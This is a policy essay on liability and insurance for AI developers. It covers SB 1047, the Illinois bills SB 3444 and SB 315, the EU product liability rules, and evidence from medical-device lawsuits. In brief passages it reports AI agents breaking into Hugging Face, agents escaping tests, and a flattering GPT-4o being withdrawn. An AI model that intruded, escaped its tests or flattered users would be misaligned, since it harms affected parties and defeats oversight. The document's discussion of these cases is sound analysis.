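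The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and a dedicated market will develop as it did for cyberattacks. The cyber market took about 20 years to mature, which seems too slow for AI. CSIS is less optimistic and wants the government to license private inspectors, an idea from Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the CSIS paper. The Insurance Services Office was already drafting exclusions for AI agents in July, before OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power for community defences, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS wrote its paper.

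### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Insurance can make a company more careless, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers counter it by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more, leaving them to pay part of each loss, and refusing to cover those who ignore basic precautions. In a 2025 study, Trout examines when these efforts outweigh the carelessness. He works for AIUC, which would gain from compulsory AI insurance, though the company did not fund the study.

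He finds insurance most promising for rare disasters that hurt bystanders, who, unlike customers, cannot punish a company for a bad product. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Insurance against frequent small releases helped slightly at best and sometimes made companies more careless, while insurance against large spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

Nuclear insurance is his strongest example. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on their findings. Its ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 years of reactor operation, whereas a government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accident data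 found the insurers' figure more accurate.

So nuclear insurers seem good at judging danger. It is harder to know how much they reduced it, because a federal regulator and the industry's own inspectors were also pressing operators to improve safety. Insurance did give the industry's inspectors some leverage, since a separate insurer owned jointly by the utilities requires its members to join the inspection body. That body once helped get a utility's chief executive dismissed by telling the board that he had ignored warnings.

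Insurers have done much worse with dangers they had not thought about. Before the attacks of September 11, 2001, they typically covered terrorism in ordinary business policies for free. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price of each dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport then rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers had modelled pandemics before Covid-19 and coped fairly well, but business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. AI insurers know that agents can escape from a test, but the next kind of failure may surprise them.

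*Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) draws the opposite lesson from cyber insurance. According to CSIS's summary of their research, insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, gave little attention to security, and enforced their shallow requirements inconsistently. They routinely reimbursed customers who paid ransoms, which arguably helped finance more attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff propose that regulators require standard reports of AI incidents, since insurers never pooled such data systematically for cyberattacks.

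Trout replies that cyber insurance has mostly been profitable. In 2017, the year of the major NotPetya and WannaCry attacks, claims and related costs came to only 32.4 percent of premiums. But an insurer can profit from customers who remain careless, so this doesn't show that insurance makes them more careful. His better replies are that insurers can require specific safeguards, as cyber insurers do with multi-factor authentication, and that even crude premiums make a company pay more as it expands.

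Both accounts could be right about the markets they describe. Cyber insurers compete for many customers, so a strict insurer can lose business to a lenient one, and its rivals benefit from any safety research it pays for. Nuclear operators must buy liability cover from a single pool, which can afford to study each plant closely. A handful of frontier developers look more like the nuclear operators, but only if the law requires them to insure and bars them from using insurers they own.

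Trout therefore wants to require only a few leading developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for specified catastrophes, from a highly rated insurer that could not exclude attacks on infrastructure or biological weapons. From talking to insurers, he thinks some might sell a few hundred million dollars of such cover for 6 to 10 percent of the insured sum, but he expects the market to fail much above $500 million. He would encourage developers to set up a jointly owned insurer, and threaten to force the insurance industry into a pool if the developers did not.

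His study also changes the main argument for compulsory insurance. In 2024 he stressed that developers could not pay for a disaster. He now thinks that Google or Microsoft could easily pay $20 billion, so other problems matter more, such as over-optimism, the race for customers and too little safety research. But no company could pay for a $1 trillion disaster, and he chose $20 billion because it is about the most that insurers could cover.

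None of this works if companies aren't liable for the harm they cause. A draft California report on frontier AI suggested that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of that harm. Comments published as the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) reply that insurance probably won't work without liability. If victims cannot sue a company, it has no liability to insure, and an insurer has no reason to inspect it because there will be no claims to pay.

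Trout's narrow rule would do nothing for most of the people now suing AI companies. His broad rule would make many developers and deployers carry about $100 million of coverage, including for ordinary injuries to customers. He thinks this would do little to prevent harm, because insurers would give small policies little attention and the largest companies would insure themselves through captives. But Trout considers only whether insurance reduces harm, not whether victims get paid, so a consumer group could reasonably prefer the broad rule. For the families suing the bankrupt Character Technologies, a policy of that size could have at least doubled the money available.

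## What has the AI industry opposed, and what has it proposed instead?

Weil's proposal for punitive damages and Trout's for compulsory insurance would both need legislation, and AI companies have resisted much milder laws. In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let the state sue developers over AI catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, and CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) lists it as failed.

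### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, written by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its final text required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", mainly mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. They also could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing such a harm. Negligence law already imposes a similar duty, but it mostly leaves enforcement to people who have been injured.

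SB 1047 made the state's Attorney General responsible for enforcement. If a violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that is $10 million and then $30 million, which is small next to $500 million of damage. The Attorney General could also recover damages, which was the bigger threat. These could include punitive damages, but only under California's usual rule, which requires malice, oppression or fraud. Weil wants to drop this kind of requirement.

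The bill would not have given victims a new right to sue, but it would have preserved their existing tort claims, and they could have cited a violation as evidence of carelessness. It would also have voided contracts that shifted the developer's liability onto its customers, much as AI Now had asked. If a company had arranged its subsidiaries to avoid liability, a court could have made the affiliated companies pay too. That would have removed one way of becoming judgment-proof, but victims still could not have recovered in full if the whole corporate group was worth less than the damage.

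### Anthropic's request for deterrence

Earlier versions of SB 1047 gave the state more power to act before anyone was hurt. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes a plan for a new state body to oversee the development of powerful models. In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) declined to support the bill as it then stood. Developers would have had to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe, and to consider guidance that state agencies had not yet written. The state could have sought large penalties even if nothing had gone wrong. Anthropic objected that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own safety policy had taken months to write, and applying it to a product launch for the first time still exposed many ambiguities.

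Anthropic asked the legislature to rely on deterrence. Each developer would publish a safety protocol, and the state would not decide what went into it. Before an accident, the state could act only against a company that failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a substandard protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

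This approach has advantages, because developers know more about their models than a new agency would, and rules written in 2024 might have locked in poor tests. But it works less well on a developer that could not pay the damages after a catastrophe, and Anthropic's letter did not propose compulsory insurance or any other solution to this problem.

The courts would also have compared a developer's protocol with best practices that developers had largely created. American judges have long refused to treat an industry's usual practices as conclusive. In the 1932 case of the tugboat *T.J. Hooper*, a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few of their competitors carried them. The final version of SB 1047 likewise let a court compare a developer's protocol with its rivals', but did not make the comparison conclusive.

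In August, the legislature gave Anthropic much of what it wanted. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports that the amendments abolished the planned Frontier Model Division and narrowed enforcement before harm occurs. The final text also dropped a clause on uniform pricing and made the quality of a developer's protocol relevant to whether the developer had taken reasonable care. Legislators kept the identity checks on large cloud computing customers and the 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. In a second letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote that tying protocols to liability would create "real incentives" to think about foreseeable risks, but it still worried that state officials could impose requirements through the rules for auditors.

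Other opponents continued to object. In its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Start-ups complained that the threshold could change to cover them and that the bill created new civil liability. Some opposition came from outside industry. In a letter of 19 August, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments but still found substantial problems with how the bill worked.

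In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom mainly objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model could be just as dangerous. He did not reject liability for catastrophes in the message. In 2025 he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It includes civil penalties but leaves out SB 1047's duty of reasonable care and its provision for damages.

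### The shield that OpenAI backed in Illinois

In Illinois, OpenAI, the industry's most prominent company, supported a bill to remove some of the liability AI laboratories already faced. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes Wired's account of this as a change for OpenAI, which had until then mostly fought bills that could make laboratories liable.

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced that bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in the Illinois General Assembly in February 2026. It would protect developers from liability for "critical harms", in which a frontier model causes or materially enables the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must result from either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct by the model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime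 if a person did it.

A developer would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Suppose a company skimps on testing and misses its model's ability to design a virus, and a terrorist then uses the model to kill thousands of people. A jury could easily find the company careless, but recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk. To prove that, the victims' families would probably need something like an internal warning that executives had read and dismissed. Conduct that bad is often enough for punitive damages under current law, so victims of a catastrophe would have to prove almost as much to get any compensation as they now must to get punitive damages.

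The threshold could also let a developer owe less for causing more deaths. At $10 million per death, a careless developer whose model caused 99 deaths could owe $990 million. If the model caused one more death in one of the ways the bill lists, the developer would owe nothing. By contrast, strict liability under the Future of Life Institute's model bill begins at a very similar threshold.

To qualify for the shield, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report summarising its risk assessments. The conditions are easy to meet:

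- The developer has to follow its protocol only "prior to the release" of the model, so it could apparently abandon it afterwards and keep the shield.
- It can skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee that a new model differs materially in capability or risk from one it has already evaluated.
- It complies automatically if it complies with another state's substantially similar framework. If California's SB 53 counts as one, a developer that already obeys California law would get the shield for nothing.

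The shield is aimed at the disasters that worry catastrophe groups. It would not have affected the families now suing over chatbot deaths, because their cases are far below the threshold. It would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face only if the damage had reached $1 billion.

OpenAI said it supported approaches like this because they reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). The publication requirements might reduce that risk a little, but it is hard to see how the shield would. A company could publish the same documents without receiving immunity for negligence in return.

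Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). That slightly overstates the case, because the bill has an exception for recklessness. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent or recklessness is an unusual standard for highly dangerous activities, because the law typically disregards the defendant's state of mind in such cases.

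By mid-April even Cunningham thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping relief from liability, according to PPC Land (2026). SB 3444 never got a committee vote. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) shows that the bill went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May after missing a series of deadlines.

### SB 3261 and the law Illinois passed

Anthropic supported SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*. As introduced, the bill would require large chatbot providers to publish a plan for protecting children and to report deaths and injuries. The Attorney General could seek up to $50,000 per violation. A child's parents would receive nothing under the bill, but they could still bring a tort suit and might use the company's plan and reports as evidence. Munis reports that the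 bill would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, but the bill as introduced has no such provision.

For catastrophic risks, SB 3261 goes beyond what Anthropic was willing to accept in 2024. The bill would bar large developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and the state could seek up to $1 million for a violation without waiting for an accident. In its letter on SB 1047, Anthropic had asked California to keep enforcement before any harm occurs to a minimum. The much smaller penalty in SB 3261 may explain some of the difference, and Anthropic may also have become more confident about what good practice looks like.

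The frontier-safety law that Illinois enacted was a third bill, SB 315. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52 to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, and lists Cunningham among the co-sponsors. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. It resembles the laws in California and New York but also requires yearly outside audits of the largest developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028.

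SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither expands nor limits private liability. Section 25 creates no private right to sue, and section 30 preserves all existing legal rights and remedies. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The law's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first penalty would be less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The law's audits may matter more to plaintiffs, because developers must publish a redacted copy of each one, and an auditor's finding that a company had ignored its own safety framework would be valuable evidence of negligence.

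| Bill | Main duty on large developers | Money the state can seek | Effect on victims' own suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | Reasonable care to prevent critical harms | 10 percent of the model's computing cost, then 30 percent; damages | Leaves them in place |
| SB 3444, Illinois (stalled) | None, but the shield depends on published documents | No penalty specified | Bars suits over critical harms unless the developer was reckless or acted intentionally |
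| SB 3261, Illinois (as introduced) | Plans, audits and no unreasonable catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation | Does not mention them |
| SB 315, Illinois (signed 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework, with audits | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Expressly preserves them |

SB 315 also includes nothing from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), which would have set out claims against developers for defective design and inadequate warnings. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored that bill, was also the chief sponsor of SB 315. Rachel Ventura, one of SB 315's chief co-sponsors, had introduced a similar bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026). So legislators who wanted more liability and one who had proposed less all supported a law that did not change it.

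### Narrower forms of protection

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in Congress in June 2025, would shield developers in more ordinary cases. It covers AI tools that doctors, lawyers, engineers and other professionals use to serve clients. If a radiologist relied on an AI system and missed a tumour, the patient could sue the radiologist for malpractice but generally could not sue the developer. In return, the developer would have to publish documents explaining how the system works and where it fails, and keep them up to date. A developer that acted recklessly or committed wilful misconduct would lose the protection.

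The RISE Act is easier to defend than SB 3444. The patient can still sue the radiologist, who usually has malpractice insurance, and a radiologist who knows a tool's weaknesses is well placed to catch its mistakes. But the radiologist cannot retrain the model or inspect most of what it learned. If the same flaw misled a thousand radiologists, the developer could fix it far more easily than they could work around it, and the Act would weaken the developer's incentive to do so. The patient could also go uncompensated if the radiologist's insurer had excluded AI.

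Under Fathom's proposal, AI companies would gain legal protection by passing an outside inspection. The government would authorise private organisations to test AI systems for risks such as harm to children or loss of control. Shana Mansbach of Fathom told a panel in February 2026 that a company that passed would get a rebuttable presumption that it had met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance* (2026). She also expected certification to help companies buy insurance and win customers.

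Plaintiffs in negligence cases already bear the burden of proof, so the presumption would matter mainly if it led judges to dismiss cases early or if overcoming it took unusually strong evidence. It would do little against strict products liability claims unless the statute extended it to them. California's SB 813 grew out of the same idea, and an early version in 2025 would have protected certified developers in suits over personal injury and property damage. Even without such a clause, a certified company could show the jury its certificate as evidence of care.

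Any such benefit depends on the quality of the inspection. Developers would choose and pay their inspectors, who might compete by being lenient. Still, a certificate based on real tests is worth much more than the documents SB 3444 would accept.

### One national rule or fifty state ones

OpenAI's main argument for federal law is that states will otherwise create what Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its Global Affairs team, called "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements". The concern is reasonable, because a company releases the same model everywhere, and complying with fifty sets of testing and reporting rules could cost a lot without making anyone safer.

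The argument is weaker now than in 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have "substantially harmonized" their laws and in effect set a national standard. Pritzker thinks Congress and the president should pass similar legislation, according to WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). States can also coordinate their safety rules without shielding anyone from liability, as SB 315 did.

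Tort law would continue to vary between states, as it always has for carmakers and drug companies. A tort verdict makes a company pay for an injury but doesn't order it to change its product, so verdicts in different states seldom impose conflicting requirements. They can still push a company to design for the strictest state, and the company might fairly object that a few plaintiff-friendly courts would then set policy for the country.

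Congress has considered broader preemption several times. In 2025 the House voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. According to PPC Land, the White House argued in its framework that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Companies have spent heavily to influence such decisions. Tolomia cites a count by the nonprofit Issue One, which found that OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft spent $50 million on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2025, though not all of that concerned AI.

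A federal ban on state "regulation" of AI might end tort suits without mentioning them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a statute barring states from imposing their own "requirements" on certain medical devices also barred a patient's tort suit, because a verdict would in effect require a different device. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a patient sue over a drug label that the federal regulator had approved. Congress had written no comparable clause for prescription drugs. The effect of AI preemption on tort suits could therefore depend on the statute's wording, such as whether it includes a clause preserving common-law claims. The AI LEAD Act would displace state law only where the two conflict.

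Preemption harms victims most if the federal law that replaces state tort law doesn't compensate them. A federal agency that could fine a developer or order it to withdraw a model might prevent more accidents than lawsuits do, but it would not pay victims' families, such as Sam Nelson's parents.

### Europe kept one directive and dropped the other

The European Union had two proposals for AI liability. One was the revised Product Liability Directive, which it adopted in October 2024 to replace a law from 1985. The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so European claimants will not have to argue that point, which OpenAI is contesting in San Francisco. Manufacturers are strictly liable for defects, and victims can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private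 property and the loss of private data.

A claimant must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. Parents in France whose son died as Sam Nelson did could ask a court for OpenAI's test records, and might not have to show exactly how the model produced its advice.

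The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. Once a claimant had shown that a company breached a relevant duty of care, a court could have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's harmful output. This would have helped people whose losses fall outside product liability law, such as job applicants rejected by biased software. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year.

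Technology trade groups lobbied against applying strict liability to software in general. Once the product directive had passed, they argued that it made a second liability law unnecessary. BEUC, the federation of European consumer organisations, supported both proposals, but wanted stronger AI rules than the Commission had proposed, and criticised the withdrawal of the AI proposal. Axel Voss, the German conservative who led work on that proposal in the European Parliament, accused the Commission of giving in to big technology companies.

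The outcome suits consumer groups much better than ethics groups. A teenager harmed by a chatbot will have a stronger claim than before, but a rejected job applicant can rely only on discrimination law and her own country's tort rules, and will often have to show how a system she has never seen made its decision.

### Misuse, open models and China

Developers argue that they should not have to pay for what criminals do with a general-purpose tool. In a 2024 letter, Anthropic accepted that a court would not, and should not, blame a laptop's manufacturer because a terrorist used the laptop to plan an attack. But it argued that AI is different because a developer can train a model to refuse, while a laptop's maker has no realistic way to prevent such use. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it.

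How much harm a developer can prevent depends on the kind of help its model gives. A man who killed a student had asked a chatbot for facts, many of which he could have found in a library. But a model that corrects a novice's mistakes in growing a virus gives him help he could not easily find elsewhere. SB 315 makes a similar distinction by excluding risks from information already publicly accessible in substantially similar form. A liability statute could do the same, which would answer much of the industry's objection without protecting a developer whose model gave expert help to a terrorist.

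Open models raise a harder problem because once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone can copy the model and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor users or withdraw it. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider in advance whether others could modify a model to cause a critical harm. Critics said this would discourage companies from releasing open models, which academics and small firms depend on.

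That could well happen for the most dangerous models. But because a release is irreversible, careful testing beforehand matters more. Under a negligence rule, a court can also weigh the benefits of openness when it decides whether the release was reasonable. Under strict liability it could not, and a university or small firm could not afford to insure against everything strangers might do with its model. The EU's product directive exempts free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which protects volunteers but not a large company that makes money from an open model.

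Companies also say that liability would help China. The costs would fall mainly on American developers, because an American plaintiff could struggle to collect from a Chinese company with no assets in the United States. If liability slowed only American companies, the most capable systems might come from developers that American courts could not reach. OpenAI told Munis that it hopes state laws will lead to a national framework that helps ensure the country "continues to lead". How much liability would slow American companies is an empirical question, and a disaster caused by skipping a cheap safety test would be unlikely to strengthen the country's position.

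### Is existing law enough?

Opponents of new liability laws can argue that tort law already covers AI. This argument is reasonable, since existing law could probably hold a careless developer liable in many cases, but it is much less persuasive from a company that is also trying to narrow that law.

OpenAI has opposed liability in both courts and legislatures. In court it argues that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, and that OpenAI is not responsible for what a criminal does with factual information. Any defendant is entitled to make such arguments, but OpenAI's support for SB 3444 shows that it also wants the law changed. The bill would have removed negligence claims over the largest disasters, even where a court would otherwise have found the company at fault.

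Anthropic described an amended SB 1047 as a way to strengthen and clarify existing tort law, and two years later it opposed the Illinois liability shield. Those positions are consistent, but Anthropic's version of liability also suited a company that already had a published safety policy, because it would have let developers write their own protocols and mostly kept regulators from intervening until after a catastrophe.

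Legislators can test whether a company believes its claim that existing law is sufficient by asking it to support a clause like section 30 of SB 315, which preserves the rights and remedies that victims already have. A company that believes the claim has little reason to object to such a clause.

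## Does liability make firms more careful, and does it slow innovation?

Nobody seems to have measured what liability does to the safety of AI systems or to the pace of AI research. The best evidence is about manufacturers, especially makers of medical devices. Like AI developers, they spend heavily on research and sell complicated products whose faults may appear only after thousands of people have used them.

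In theory, liability could either encourage or slow innovation. A company that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to invent a safer product, but also a reason to abandon a useful one whose risks it cannot predict. Liability could also change what companies invent without changing how much they invent.

### Research spending and damage caps

*Does Product Liability Make Us Safer?*, by the economist Viscusi, describes a 1993 study he did with Michael Moore of large American manufacturers in the 1980s. They compared each firm's liability insurance costs, relative to sales, with its research spending. At low and moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more research and more new products, but at very high levels the relationship reversed. For the average firm, liability costs raised research spending relative to sales by about 15 percent.

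Viscusi interprets this work pessimistically, stressing the firms with very high costs. He adds that industries with many patents and fast technical change had high liability costs relative to sales, which he takes as a sign that courts dislike unfamiliar technology. Other economists cite the 1993 study as evidence that liability usually encourages research. The data fit both interpretations, but the study is weak evidence of causation, because a company with dangerous, research-heavy products might have both high premiums and a large research budget for reasons unrelated to the law.

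AI developers probably still have low liability costs relative to sales, since no jury seems to have ruled against a chatbot maker yet. Punitive awards on the scale Weil proposes could quickly raise those costs.

In *Tort Reform and Innovation*, the economists Galasso and Luo (2016) studied states that capped damages for pain and suffering between 1985 and 2005. The caps lowered what a doctor could expect to lose in a malpractice suit. Patents on medical instruments were about 14 percent lower where a cap was in force, the opposite of what we would expect if liability stifled innovation. The drop came mostly after five years, and it was much larger in fields such as surgery and orthopaedics, where patients often sue, than in dentistry. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so a general slump in those states is an unlikely explanation.

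Galasso and Luo think that doctors who fear lawsuits buy devices that make mistakes less likely, and buy fewer of them once a cap on damages reduces that fear. Patients may not have lost much from the absence of some of the inventions that the caps discouraged, since a device can protect a doctor from lawsuits without improving treatment much. The caps had no detectable effect on the best patents, measured by how often later patents cited them.

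In an AI case, the doctor would be the deployer. The result suggests that liability for hospitals and other deployers could push developers towards safer tools even if nobody can sue the developer. That somewhat strengthens the case for the RISE Act's shield for developers of professional tools. The same reasoning doesn't apply when a teenager uses a chatbot at home, because there is no professional customer to demand a safer one.

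### When suppliers walk away

The clearest example of liability suppressing innovation involves the raw materials for medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 after widespread problems with its implants. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had far more money. Patients with silicone breast implants also sued the silicone suppliers. These large chemical companies earned only a small part of their revenue from implants, and a growing number of them stopped selling to makers of any kind of implant.

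*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) compares patents on implants with patents on other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. It excludes jaw and breast implants to see whether the effect spread to other implants. After 1990, implant patents fell by 36 percent relative to the others. American firms' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign firms, which had better access to foreign polymers. This suggests that the decline came more from a shortage of materials than from patients' fear of implants. Patenting by the polymer makers did not decline.

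They estimate that the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting any benefit from avoiding faulty ones. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting recovered gradually four to five years later.

Galasso and Luo think something similar could happen in AI, where many start-ups could go bankrupt if they lost a big case, making their suppliers the obvious targets for lawsuits. Chip makers and cloud companies are in a similar position to DuPont, which did not design the jaw joints. Frontier developers are less like DuPont because they decide how their models behave. But a developer strictly liable for everything its customers built might well stop selling access to start-ups in risky fields such as medicine. Trout's proposal to make the developer the only defendant would protect chip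 makers, but developers would still have this reason to turn start-ups away.

### While a lawsuit is running

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, followed 45 leading medical device makers from 1995 to 2020. They matched mass lawsuits with the firms' applications to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell new devices. While a firm was defending a suit over one type of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type in any given year. Over an average case, which lasted about seven years, the typical defendant would have had about one fewer year with a new application.

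Rivals selling the same type of device also slowed down, by about half as much. But the slowdown did not spread to other types of device, applications recovered soon after the case ended, and patenting did not fall. The companies apparently kept inventing but delayed selling new devices. Their lawyers may have caused some of the delay, because plaintiffs can use a redesign made during a lawsuit as evidence that the old design was defective.

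A firm with a failing product might have launched fewer devices anyway, so Galasso and Luo also looked for changes that made suits more or less likely for reasons other than a failing product. One was the 2008 *Riegel* decision, which barred many suits over devices that had passed the FDA's strictest review. These tests again linked lawsuits to fewer new devices. But the central estimates imply that a suit reduces the yearly chance of an application by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible, so the tests are evidence for the direction of the effect but not its size.

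The lawsuits also shifted the firms' work toward safety. About 6.6 percent of the firms' patents concerned safety, judging by keywords in their titles and abstracts. That share rose by 1.7 percentage points during a suit and returned to its earlier level afterwards.

A lawsuit might hurt an AI developer more than it hurts a device maker. A company defending its hip implants can still launch pacemakers, but a general-purpose model may be nearly all that an AI company sells, so a slowdown in that one product could affect most of its business. But an AI company can change its software within days and does not need the FDA's permission for most changes.

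### Did fewer people get hurt?

More safety patents do not necessarily mean fewer injuries, so Galasso and Luo checked later reports of malfunctions, injuries and deaths. Devices that firms introduced during a suit led to fewer reports than devices they introduced before it. Compared with those earlier devices, the share of reports involving injury or death was 21 percentage points lower for devices introduced during the suit and 47 points lower for devices introduced after it. These are large improvements, but the study could not measure the risk per patient because nobody knew how many patients had used each device. Doctors may also have stopped using those types of device on their sickest patients.

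A study by Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd, however, suggests that reducing liability can save lives. According to Viscusi, they compared states that reduced liability between 1981 and 2000, for example by capping damages, with states that did not. Accidental deaths, excluding those involving motor vehicles, fell in the reforming states relative to the others. They estimated that the reforms saved 24,000 lives over the two decades. One possible explanation is that liability makes products that prevent accidents more expensive or keeps them off the market. But the estimate includes deaths from accidents that no product caused, and the reforming states may have changed other policies at the same time.

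Most improvements in safety probably have causes other than liability. American traffic deaths fell from 33 per 10,000 vehicles in 1913 to 1.5 in 2008, and Viscusi finds no sign that surges in liability costs followed surges in accidents. Neither finding shows how many people would have died without liability. There is moderately good evidence that lawsuits push companies towards safer designs, but the evidence that they reduce total injuries is weak and contradictory.

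### What chatbot companies changed after families sued

Chatbot companies announced changes soon after families sued them. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI on 22 October 2024. That week, the company announced changes to its models for minors, clearer reminders that its characters were not real people, and a notice for users who had been on the app for an hour. Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. A week later, OpenAI promised parental controls, which it released on 29 September. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI said that from 25 November it would no longer let users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

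Timing alone does not show that the lawsuits caused any of these changes. Newspapers covered Garcia's story the week she sued, and Character.AI said it had already been investing in safety for six months. By October 2025 the Federal Trade Commission was investigating companion chatbots, California had passed a law on them, and two senators had just proposed a ban on AI companions for minors. Character.AI's announcement cited news reports and questions from regulators.

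Companies also made changes without being sued first. At the end of August 2025, two weeks after a press report on its internal guidelines, Meta restricted what its chatbots would discuss with teenagers, although no wrongful-death suit over its chatbots was publicly known. OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, four months before Raine's parents sued.

A better test would compare companies that faced lawsuits with similar companies that did not, but there are few chatbot makers and the same news reached all of them. The effect of the lawsuits is also hard to separate from that of political pressure. Garcia and Raine's father both testified before a Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and their lawsuits had helped make them well known.

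### What companies write down

Liability may also affect how much a company tries to find out about its own products. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that negligence law could discourage developers from investigating or recording their models' risks, because a plaintiff could use the records to prove carelessness. The Tumbler Ridge families, for instance, rely on evidence that OpenAI's systems flagged the killer's account, and they would have less evidence if the company had never checked.

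Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argue that good documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability. They draw on case studies of nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and cybersecurity, including research in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that thorough records could help a nuclear operator defend itself. They did not measure the effect. It probably depends on whether the records show that a company fixed the dangers it found or ignored them, since evidence that it ignored them would help the plaintiff.

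Evidence from medical devices gives companies some reason to worry about public records in particular. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device report many problems to a database that the public could not see, which eventually held 5.8 million reports. Galasso and Luo found that reports made lawsuits more likely only when they were public. If the same holds for AI, mandatory incident reporting will help plaintiffs mainly when the reports become public.

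### Should tort law lead or follow?

Even if liability makes companies more careful, regulation might do it better. Van der Merwe and colleagues say they would probably choose regulation if they had to choose one. They want tort law to fill the gap until regulators act and to support regulation afterwards. Apart from the difficulty of proving causation and the limits on what a company can pay, they note that cases can take years or even decades. Most cases also settle, so courts get few chances to state a rule that other developers could follow. Tort law also does little about harms such as election interference, which affect a whole society without injuring anyone in particular.

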